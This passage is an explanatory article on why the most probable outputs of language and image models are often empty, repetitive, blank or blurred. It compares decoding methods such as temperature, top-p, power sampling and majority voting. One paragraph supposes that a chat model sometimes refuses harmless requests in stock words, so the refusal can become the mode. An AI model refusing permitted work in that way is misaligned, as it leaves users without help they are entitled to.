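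Yoshida and colleagues conclude from these results that removing the empty outputs does not reveal other kinds of bad output, provided the length is sufficient. One of their examples suggests this is slightly too strong, because fixing the length removes the empty text but not every stock phrase of the right length. The most probable 10-token translation of a sentence about the possible sale of a steel plant was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title.

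#### Searching for acceptable answers

Conditioning on length was not enough for LLaMA, which had too many kinds of bad mode. The authors instead looked for the most probable text among acceptable ones. An exact search would have taken too much computation, so they guided a beam search with a classifier that estimates, from a partial text, the probability that the finished text will be acceptable. The search ranks partial texts by their log-probability plus the log of the classifier's estimate.

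To train the classifier, the researchers generated answers with LLaMA-7B and labelled them with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. About 82% of the answers counted as unacceptable. The researchers then compared guided and ordinary beam search on 248 new prompts. Human raters preferred the guided answer 55% of the time and the ordinary one 30.5%, with the rest tied. Avoiding empty answers accounted for only part of the gain. Where ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the reward model still scored the guided answer higher in 59.9% of cases and lower in 19%.

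This is weaker evidence than the exact searches. The reward model's labels favor good answers in general, so the classifier did more than screen out broken ones. The same reward model also supplied one of the scores. The experiment shows that LLaMA-7B has fairly probable answers that people like, but it doesn't show that the model's single most probable acceptable answer is good.

### A perfect model with an empty mode

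As the example of the scientific abstracts showed, a model without any errors can have a bad text as its mode. If bad texts are more common, this can happen with far fewer good texts than in that example. Suppose 0.1% of the training targets for some input are empty, and the rest are spread evenly over 2²⁰ good texts, or about a million. This many texts could come from just 20 independent choices between two equally good wordings. A perfectly trained model reproduces these proportions:

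- The empty text has a probability of 0.001.
- Each good text has a probability of 0.999/2²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The empty text is therefore about 1,050 times as probable as any good one, so exact search returns it every time, even though 99.9% of samples are good. For a good text to be the most probable output, the developers would have to cut the share of empty targets to below about one in a million.

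Sampling would hardly reveal the problem. In 1,000 samples, the empty text would appear once on average, and there is a 62% chance that no good text would appear twice. The empty text would look like another rare output, much as it did in Eikema and Aziz's samples.

If a model gives the empty text a probability of 0.1%, the empty text becomes the most probable output once there are about 1,000 equally good answers. Ten two-way choices are enough to produce that many. Longer texts usually involve more choices, so the empty text should be the most probable output more often when answers are long, even if its own probability stays the same.

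### Which cause does the evidence support?

When exact search shows that a model's most probable output is empty, search errors can't be the cause. The remaining possible causes are noise in the training data, errors in the model, a bias towards short texts, and entropy alone.

Noise in training data can make an empty text the most probable output. Yoshida examined 1.9 million German–English pairs from European Parliament proceedings, a collection widely used to train translation models. The English side was empty in 0.39% of them, which made the empty text the most common English "sentence". At that rate, the empty text becomes the most probable output once wording a translation involves about eight two-way choices. Developers can filter out empty lines, but fragments are harder to catch, such as a pair that gives only "And" as the English for a whole German clause.

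The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Ott and colleagues (2018), which Yoshida describes. They added noise by replacing some target translations with copies of the source sentence. When 1% of the targets were copies, the BLEU score for beam search with a beam size of 20 fell by 3.3 points. At 10%, accuracy fell by more than half for every search method except greedy decoding. Alpaca's "no output" tag fits the same pattern, because it appears in only 28 of 52,000 training examples but is the most probable output for 4.6% of prompts.

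**Model error.** The story model gives an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Noise in the training data does not explain this, because the training stories are much cleaner than translation data. Yoshida calls it definite model error and thinks it is probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

Some error of this kind is built into the models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the standard formula for a token's probability, which is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all tokens' scores. An exponential is never zero, so the model always gives some probability to ending the text immediately, even if no training text is empty. Shi and colleagues (2020), whose work Yoshida summarises, suspected that using the same end token at every position made this worse. When they gave each position its own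 end token, beam search produced empty translations much less often.

**Length bias.** Stahlberg and Byrne blamed a bias towards short texts, but Eikema and Aziz's samples were close to the right length, so the distribution as a whole had little such bias. Alpaca's 151-token mode is also hard to explain by a simple preference for short texts. In MarianMT, the mode is empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation falls slightly. The example above predicts this, because the probability of any one good translation falls exponentially as the number of choices grows, faster than the probability of an empty one.

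When entropy is the only factor, with no noise or error, the mode is a good text, though it may be dull. Yoshida imagines a four-word sentence in which each word has a 10% chance of being a particular common word and a 1% chance of being each of 90 rare ones. The mode consists of four common words, but 66% of samples consist of four rare ones. Entropy cannot add a bad text to the distribution, but it determines how much probability a bad text needs to become the mode.

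Results from the chat models support this combined explanation. Yoshida estimated the entropy of each model's answers from five samples per prompt. Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes almost exclusively when entropy was above a certain level. LLaMA also had them at low entropy, but it was trained on web pages, where a text can properly end right after the prompt.

According to Yoshida's summary, Riley and Chiang (2022) deliberately varied the entropy by training translation models on source sentences with parts missing. Beam-search outputs became longer and less repetitive as they restored more of the source. They suspected that the models were not sensitive enough to context, which would be a model error, so their experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

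Researchers can tell noise from error in a particular model by comparing the probability it assigns to a bad text with how often such texts occur in its training data. The story model fails this test. Stahlberg and Byrne do not report how many of their training targets were empty, so their 51.8% could reflect noise, error or both.

### Newer chat models

The largest models in these exact searches have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. Evidence about newer models is less direct. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares base models with aligned ones, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Aligned models concentrate their probability on fewer continuations. On science and mathematics questions from a standard test, changing the decoding settings typically shifted aligned models' results by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for base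 models.

Lower entropy should make bad modes rarer, and Alpaca and Guanaco did have far fewer than LLaMA. But lower entropy also makes outputs less varied. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 twenty times for a sonnet about language processing, and eighteen of the sonnets began with "Upon".

Refusals are a likely source of bad modes in chat models, because they tend to use the same few phrases. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writes one of many good answers. If no single answer has a probability above 1%, the refusal is the mode.

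## When is a more probable text a better answer?

A language model's most probable text is often empty or repetitive, yet favouring more probable text often improves its answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised a small model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 50% to 75% without further training, by favouring whole solutions to which the model already gave a high probability. Milder versions of this idea are common. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, runs its web interface at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Whether favouring probable text helps depends on which texts are the alternatives and how strongly the method favours the more probable ones.

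### Adjusting one token at a time

Plain sampling is likely to pick an implausible token somewhere in a long text, and every later token then depends on it. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, in which case a text of 500 tokens almost certainly contains at least one. The usual remedies change the next-token probabilities before each draw.

Temperature, T, raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

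p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

Here v is a token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Temperatures between 0 and 1 make improbable tokens rarer but don't remove them.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, does remove them. It finds the smallest set A of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and draws from that set alone:

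p_A(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in A} p(u) for v in A, and 0 otherwise

The set of tokens kept is small when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and large when it spreads probability over many, whereas the older top-k rule always keeps the same number.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the idea of typicality to single tokens. The method computes the entropy H of the next-token distribution and ranks tokens by how far their negative log-probability lies from it:

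|−log p(v) − H|

It keeps the tokens with the smallest distances until their total probability reaches a threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, as top-p does. The table shows these rules applied to an invented distribution for the word after "The weather today is".

| Token | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, threshold 0.9 | Locally typical, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
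| sunny | 50% | 77% | 53% | 0% |
| cold | 20% | 12% | 21% | 57% |
| wet | 15% | 7% | 16% | 43% |
| mild | 10% | 3% | 11% | 0% |
| purple | 5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

Locally typical sampling drops "sunny", the most probable word, because its negative log-probability of 1 bit is further from the entropy of 1.92 bits than the 2.32 bits of "cold" or the 2.74 bits of "wet". With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep the same four words as top-p.

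Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* that readers find highly predictable text dull and highly unpredictable text hard to process. They generated stories and news summaries with seven decoding methods and asked five people to rate each text. For stories, human-written texts and the best-rated generated ones had negative log-probabilities clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to be too probable. Quality therefore rose with probability up to a point and then fell.

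Locally typical sampling made little difference to the ratings. On a five-point scale, average scores for stories ranged from 4.09 to 4.15 across all sampling methods, with a standard error of 0.02, and the human-written stories scored 4.12. For summaries, beam search scored 4.35 and locally typical sampling 4.32, a gap of about one standard error. A summary leaves fewer choices open than a story does, so beam search is probably less likely to go wrong on summaries.

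According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems in 2026 normally combine temperature with top-p. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the default temperature of their developer interfaces to 1. DeepSeek uses 0.6 and recommends 0.5 to 0.7, because lower values lead to endless repetition and higher ones to incoherence. Several of the newest models reject any custom setting.

### Sharpening whole texts

Temperature acts on one token at a time. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each complete text x to a power α above 1:

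p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_x′ p(x′)^α

The sum runs over all possible texts. With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows the distribution concentrates on the mode. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) describes it as a soft form of mode-seeking. It is the distribution that maximises the average log-probability of the texts plus 1/α times the entropy, so α sets how much variety the sampler gives up for higher probability.

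Sampling at a temperature of 1/α does not produce the power distribution. Suppose a solution to an algebra problem starts with "Factor", which has a probability of 0.4, or "Expand", which has a probability of 0.6. "Factor" has one continuation and "Expand" has two equally probable ones, so the three complete solutions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Let α be 4, so that the matching temperature is 0.25.

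- Temperature compares 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 with 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, and chooses "Factor" 16% of the time.
- The power distribution compares 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, and chooses "Factor" 61% of the time.

The rules differ because the power distribution multiplies a token's low-temperature weight by a factor for what can follow it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) credits this decomposition to Ji and colleagues. The factor is the sum of the continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α. It is 1 for "Factor" and 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for "Expand".

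Karan and Du consider this look-ahead valuable for reasoning. A wrong step can seem likely when it is chosen but lead only to improbable continuations, and the power distribution makes such steps less likely. But each continuation can also be improbable because there are many good ways to word what comes next. In the earlier example, a perfect model gives the empty text a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest among about a million good texts. The power distribution with α = 2 produces the empty text 51% of the time. With α = 4, it produces a good text only about once in 1.2 million draws.

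Token-level temperature has the opposite effect in this example. If a good text starts with one of two equally likely words, a temperature of 0.25 cuts the probability of ending immediately from 0.001 to about 8 × 10⁻¹². Applying the same exponent to whole texts instead of tokens can make that empty text almost certain.

### Karan and Du's sampler

Nobody can add up p(x)^α over all possible texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs the ratio between two texts' probabilities. Their sampler works in blocks of 192 tokens, with α = 4:

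1. Extend the text by one block, sampling at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, again at a temperature of 0.25.
3. Accept the new version x′ in place of the old version x with the probability given below. Otherwise keep x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

The acceptance probability is

min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′|x)]}

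where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The q terms correct for the fact that the sampler proposes some texts more often than others. With enough repetitions, the output follows the power distribution. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems called MATH500, ten repetitions per block meant generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the three models. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last column shows results for versions of the models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

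| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

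Power sampling outperforms plain sampling in all six rows and comes close to or exceeds reinforcement learning. In five of the six, though, low temperature alone achieves more than two-thirds of power sampling's gain over plain sampling.

These results do not show that the most probable solution is the best one. Karan and Du write that maximising likelihood directly is not necessarily optimal for reasoning, and accuracy on MATH500 peaked at α = 4. Their sampler also only roughly approximates the true power distribution. It starts from low-temperature text and makes only ten proposals per block, so it would hardly ever propose an immediate ending, even for a model whose most probable output is empty. Its MATH500 solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for plain sampling.

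Later work has made the method faster, but how widely it helps is still unclear. *Power-SMC* (2026) grows many partial texts in parallel and resamples them according to their weights. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and found little benefit. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 both solved 10%, while greedy decoding solved 11%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding and more than the 9.6% for ordinary sampling. Across all the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer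 rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

### Probability and correctness at four levels

Zenn and Geiping tested the assumption behind all these methods, that more probable answers are more often correct. They used 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were post-trained assistants. They took up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA (medical questions), three subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things such as format.

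The eight decoding methods were temperature, top-k, top-p, a rule that drops every token below a fixed probability, beam search, best-of-N, and two samplers for the power distribution, one of them Power-SMC. Best-of-N draws N texts and returns the most probable one. Zenn and Geiping then compared probability with correctness at four levels.

| Level | What varies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question | More probable answers are usually more often correct |
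| Within a method | A setting, such as the number of beams | Probability nearly always changes, but accuracy rises about as often as it falls |
| Across methods | The decoding method | More probable outputs are not reliably more accurate |
| Within a question | Repeated answers to it | Correlations centre on zero, except on MATH500 |

For each model, decoding method and benchmark, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. The correlation was close to perfect on MATH500 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and weaker but positive on four of the other benchmarks. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, which makes the correlations look stronger than they are for individual answers. Rank correlations on the individual answers showed the same pattern, but it was weaker.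 The choice of decoding method made little difference.

IFEval was the exception. Base models had negative and often large correlations, so their more probable answers broke the instructions more often, while post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen few examples of instructions during training, or may fail to separate likely texts that obey an instruction from likely texts that ignore it.

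The link between probability and correctness was also stronger where models were more accurate. Across all the datasets, methods and models, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Training a model on its own most probable answers could therefore reinforce its mistakes on tasks it does badly. When Zenn and Geiping trained Qwen3 base models on the models' own high-probability answers, results often improved on MATH500 and were mixed elsewhere.

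Zenn and Geiping compared a baseline temperature of 0.25 with other methods, each at its best setting, chosen after seeing the results. Even with this advantage, none of the other methods reliably beat the baseline on all six benchmarks. The power samplers found more probable texts, but these were not always more accurate. In Karan and Du's results, however, power sampling beat low temperature in 11 of 12 comparisons. The disagreement may arise because Zenn and Geiping used more benchmarks or because they used different samplers for the power distribution.

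The last comparison was between answers to the same question, with 32 answers per question sampled at a temperature of 0.25. Correct answers were more probable than wrong ones for some questions and less probable for about as many. MATH500 was the only benchmark with a clearly positive average correlation between probability and correctness. The correlation tended to be higher for questions that the model answered correctly more often.

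### How probability can predict success without picking the right answer

The findings within datasets and within questions are compatible if probability mainly reflects how hard a question is. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 20% of the time. Its answers have log-probabilities of about −20 on the easy question and −60 on the hard one, and for each question, any right answer is as probable as any wrong one. Among all the answers to both questions, the more probable ones are correct more often. But choosing the most probable of ten answers to the hard question still gives a right answer only 20% of the time.

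Length doesn't seem to be the main cause of this pattern. It could produce a similar one, because harder questions may need longer answers and each token lowers the probability, but dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens left the rank correlations within datasets almost unchanged.

For decoding, only the comparison within a question matters, since a decoder has to choose among answers to the question in front of it. A formula in Zenn and Geiping's paper makes this exact. Let f(x) be 1 if text x is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When α increases slightly, the expected accuracy on a question changes at the rate

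d/dα E[f(x)] = Cov(f(x), log p(x))

where the expected value and the covariance are both taken over answers drawn from the power distribution. The reason is that a small increase in α raises the share of texts with an above-average log-probability and lowers the share of the rest, in proportion to their distance from the average. Sharpening therefore improves accuracy on a question only while its correct answers have a higher average log-probability than its wrong ones. This fits the benchmark results: power sampling had its clearest advantage over low temperature on MATH500, the one dataset with a positive average correlation within questions.

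The formula also suggests why favouring more probable text can help a lot at first and little after that. At a temperature of 1, an unlucky token derails some samples, and these tend to be both improbable and wrong. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 removes most of them. Zenn and Geiping measured the correlations within questions at that lower temperature, among answers that were already fairly probable, so their finding mostly concerns what further sharpening would add.

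### Adding up the support for an answer

The most probable text can be wrong even when most of a model's probability supports the right answer. Suppose a model is asked what a $100 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. One short text, with a probability of 10%, treats the two changes as cancelling out and gives the answer as $100. Another 900 texts contain the correct calculation in slightly different words and give the correct answer, $96. Each of these has a probability of 0.1%, for a total of 90%.

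| Rule | Probability of answering $100 | Probability of answering $96 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one sample | 10% | 90% |
| Power distribution over texts, α = 2 | 92% | 8% |
| Power distribution over texts, α = 4 | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Most probable text | 100% | 0% |
| Majority vote over 11 samples | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The wrong text is 100 times as probable as any single correct one, so any rule that sharpens the distribution over whole texts shifts probability towards it. The vote adds up the probabilities of all the texts that share an answer, which shifts the choice towards the correct answer.

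Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this kind of vote under the name self-consistency. A model writes out its reasoning r and then a final answer a. The probability of the answer is the sum over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it:

P(a) = Σ_r p(r, a)

The most common final answer among a model's samples estimates the model's most probable final answer. Choosing the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math word problems to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding.

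Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text, and accuracy fell to 59.9%. Sampling already makes probable texts appear more often, so these weights count probability twice. In the coat question, about four of 40 samples would be the short wrong text and 36 would be correct, but the wrong answer would score 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the right one only 36 × 0.001 = 0.036. On average, each answer's score is proportional to the sum of its texts' squared probabilities, as in the power distribution with α = 2. Weighting by the average probability per token lowered accuracy only slightly, to 74.1%, because these averages were nearly the same for all the solutions. Zenn and Geiping likewise found that plain votes usually beat weighted ones when the samples came from low-temperature decoding.

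A vote over samples can only find the answer with the highest total probability under the model. If 60% of the probability is on the same wrong answer, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

Voting also needs answers that can be matched exactly. Two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical, so each would get a single vote. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) addresses this by raising the answer's total probability P(a) to a power K, instead of the probability of each text. When K is a whole number, P(a)^K is the probability that K independent attempts all end in the answer a. To approximate this, the method generates several lines of reasoning in parallel and then writes one answer for all of them, favouring tokens that are probable after every line. It was more accurate than power sampling on mathematics and programming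 tests, and up to 38 times faster on problems that need long reasoning. On mathematics, where answers are easy to match, it came close to majority voting.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz used for translation, covers these cases with one formula. It returns the text y that agrees best, on average, with texts y′ drawn from the model:

ŷ = argmax_y E[u(y, y′)]

The utility u(y, y′) measures how well y would serve if y′ were the right output. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the rule returns the mode. If u is 1 whenever two texts have the same final answer, the rule returns a text with the majority answer. With this second utility, the short wrong text in the coat question scores 0.1 and every correct text scores 0.9. Eikema and Aziz used a measure of similarity between sentences.

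The result depends on how well the utility captures the differences that matter. "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" share most of their words. A utility based on word overlap would count each as support for the other, even though confusing them could harm a patient.

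## Why do image models rate blurred, blank and unfamiliar pictures as likely?

Image models often give blank, blurred or unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than the photographs they were trained on. Researchers have shown this by testing models on pictures from other sources and by searching for the pictures with the highest likelihood. They have offered at least seven explanations, most of which are compatible with one another.

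### House numbers and photographs

A classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an input is unlike anything in its training data. An old proposal for catching such inputs is to fit a generative model to the same data and reject anything with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

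The researchers trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it assigned to pictures from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A second test used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

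| Pictures | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New pictures from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign collection | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (digits) |
| One flat shade | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between new photographs and pictures of house numbers is about 3,300 bits per picture, so a typical house number has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph. The likelihoods of the house numbers were higher as a whole, so a few odd pictures do not explain the gap. A plain grey square had an even higher likelihood, and only random noise had the low likelihood that the proposal relies on.

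Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with an autoregressive model, PixelCNN, and with a VAE. Glow also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its own training data when trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, or ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. The ImageNet model gave modestly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 too. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training.

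In each pair of collections, the simpler-looking one gets the higher likelihood, whichever of the two the model was trained on. A model trained on house numbers gives photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a model trained on digits gives clothes a lower likelihood than digits. So the models do not simply favour unfamiliar pictures.

GANs also seem to rate such pictures as likely, even though they do not have a usable likelihood. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) added a little Gaussian noise to the output of several highly realistic GANs and estimated the density of the result. Out-of-distribution pictures tended to have a higher density than in-distribution ones, and density fell as the local variation in a picture rose. Since GAN training does not maximise likelihood, maximum-likelihood training is probably not the only cause. But the added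 noise may itself give flat pictures a higher density. It makes density depend on the squared distance to the nearest pictures the GAN can generate, and a flat picture is easier to approximate than a detailed one.

### Searching for high-density pictures

House numbers are just one foreign source that someone happened to try. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, instead looked for the pictures to which a diffusion model gives an especially high density. One common way to sample from such a model follows the equation

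dx = [f(t) x − g(t)² ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dW

Here x is the noisy picture at time t, and f and g are fixed by the noise schedule. The term ∇log p_t(x) is the direction in which density rises fastest, which a neural network estimates, and dW is fresh random noise. Time runs backwards from noise to picture, so the minus sign moves x towards higher density. The high-density sampler works as follows:

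1. Choose a noise level at which to switch methods.
2. Start from pure noise and sample in the ordinary way down to that level. Many different clean pictures could still come out of the result.
3. Remove the remaining noise with the same equation, but leave out the last term, so that no fresh noise enters.
4. Return the clean picture.

Step 3 keeps the full push towards high density and removes the noise that normally counteracts it. The standard deterministic sampler also adds no fresh noise, but it halves the push to compensate, so it still draws from the model's ordinary distribution.

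If the data followed a Gaussian distribution, step 3 would lead almost exactly to the most probable clean picture given the noisy one, but for real pictures it is an approximation. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an equation that follows the mode exactly when a smooth path to it exists, but each step would need at least 6,000 times as much computation for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 400,000 times as much for one of 256 × 256 pixels. Their results therefore show what very likely pictures look like but don't identify the most likely one.

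When the sampler switched at a high noise level, it produced blank pictures. At a moderate level it produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and at a low level it produced blurred pictures. The noise level probably matters because a very noisy picture determines little of the final composition, so the most likely completion leaves out nearly everything. At low noise the composition is already settled, so the most likely completion can leave out only the fine texture.

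On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared the high-density pictures at several noise levels with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy picture. None of the ordinary completions was likelier. Ordinary samples from one CIFAR-10 model averaged 4.2 to 4.4 bits per dimension, depending on the sampler, while the high-density pictures averaged between 2.65 and 0.24 (lower values mean higher likelihood). For a model of faces, ordinary samples averaged 1.01, and high-density samples averaged −2.58 at one sampler setting and −4.01 at another. Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1.

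The same pattern appears in a model that doesn't work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion v2.1 removes noise from a compressed representation of the image, and it also produced cartoon-like or blurred pictures under this method, even when prompts began with "A photo of".

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred real test photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. They also compared each picture's likelihood with its size as a PNG file, a format that compresses without loss, and reported a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in the picture. Likelihood falls as the file gets larger.

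The 97% figure also pools 192 pictures at each of seven blur strengths, from none to very heavy. Blurring shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, so a high correlation across the whole set is expected. It does not show how closely file size and likelihood are related among unaltered photographs.

### Controlling detail through density

Experiments that change a picture's density during generation give stronger evidence that density affects detail. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, studied two ways to do this. The older one shrinks the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, which keeps the picture's subject but removes detail. The starting noise is Gaussian, so shrinking it moves it towards the centre, where the density is highest.

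A higher density at the start does not always mean a higher density at the end. It does under a condition derived in the paper. In tests on random starting points, the condition held for 97% of the points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all of them in EDM2, a larger model trained on ImageNet.

Their own method, density guidance, lets the user choose a quantile q of the log density. Setting q to 0.99, for example, asks for a picture denser than about 99% of ordinary ones. At each step the method multiplies the push towards higher density by

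η = 1 + √(2D) × Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ ∇log p_t(x)‖²

where D is the number of values in the picture, σ is the current noise level, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share q of its probability. At the start of sampling the denominator is about D. For a picture with 3,072 values and q = 0.99, the push is therefore only about 6% stronger than usual.

Raising q makes pictures smoother, and lowering it adds texture, while the subject and layout stay much the same. Pictures with extremely low density tend to be broken, and those with extremely high density tend to be sketches or blurs, so a good sampler has to avoid both extremes.

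In EDM2, an image's negative log density correlated with its PNG file size at up to 84%. The correlation was strongest for images that still contained a moderate amount of noise. Density also differed by subject, with clearly different distributions for foxes and whistles, so an image's likelihood depends partly on what it shows.

### Typicality

High-density pictures can be too rare to appear among samples, just as the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is. For example, Glow assigns a grey CIFAR-sized picture 0.589 bits per dimension, which is a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹. There are 256³, or 2²⁴, possible solid colours. If Glow gave each of them that probability, they would together make up 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁵ of its output, or about one picture in 10⁵³⁷, even though each would be about 2⁸⁸³² times as probable as a typical photograph.

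A similar estimate explains why the CIFAR-10 model never produces pictures of house numbers. A Glow model trained on house-number pictures averages 2.057 bits per dimension on new ones, so their entropy is at most about 6,319 bits. This means there are roughly 2⁶³¹⁹ typical house-number pictures at most. The CIFAR-10 model gives each of them a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹, so together they would make up at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its output.

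Typicality explains how a picture can have a very high density and never appear, but not which pictures get the high density. For example, it doesn't explain why a CIFAR-10 model tends to give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, but traffic signs a lower one.

### Means and variances

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a statistical explanation. They first split Glow's log-likelihood into two parts, the log density of the noise and the correction for stretching. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as one would hope, but the stretching term was much higher. To test whether stretching was the cause, they trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere. It still assigned house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs.

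For that restricted model they could approximate the gap. They assumed that the two collections have the same average picture, which is roughly true, and kept only the first terms of an expansion around it. The gap in average log-likelihood is then about

[12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²] / (2σ²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which pixel variance in CIFAR-10 exceeds that in SVHN, one for each colour. The α terms depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's noise. Because the α terms are squared, they cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN's house numbers whatever the weights are. This is consistent with the finding that averaging over five models did not fix the problem. The paper describes SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance.

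If this explanation is right, moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, because it lowers the variance. It did so for both collections. It was also true under the ImageNet model that the lower a collection's variance, the higher its likelihood.

But the formula covers only flows with constant stretching, and its derivation ignores correlations between pixels. It also assumes that the two sets of images have equal means, so it doesn't cover white digits on a black background, which are much darker than an average photograph. CIFAR-10 models give these digits a higher likelihood too.

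### Complexity and local patterns

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argued in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that an image's simplicity affects its likelihood most. They ranked image collections by their likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Solid colours ranked highest, followed by drawn characters, digits and clothes, which all have large empty backgrounds. Traffic signs and varied photographs came near the bottom, and random noise came last.

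To vary complexity, they took pictures of random noise and replaced each block of pixels with its average. Pictures with larger blocks got higher likelihoods. They attributed this to complexity, but averaging also lowers contrast. When the blocks are 32 × 32 pixels, which covers the whole picture, the standard deviation of brightness between pictures is only about 2 levels, compared with 74 in the original noise. The experiment therefore can't show whether simplicity or low variance raised the likelihoods, and the dark digits are better evidence that complexity matters.

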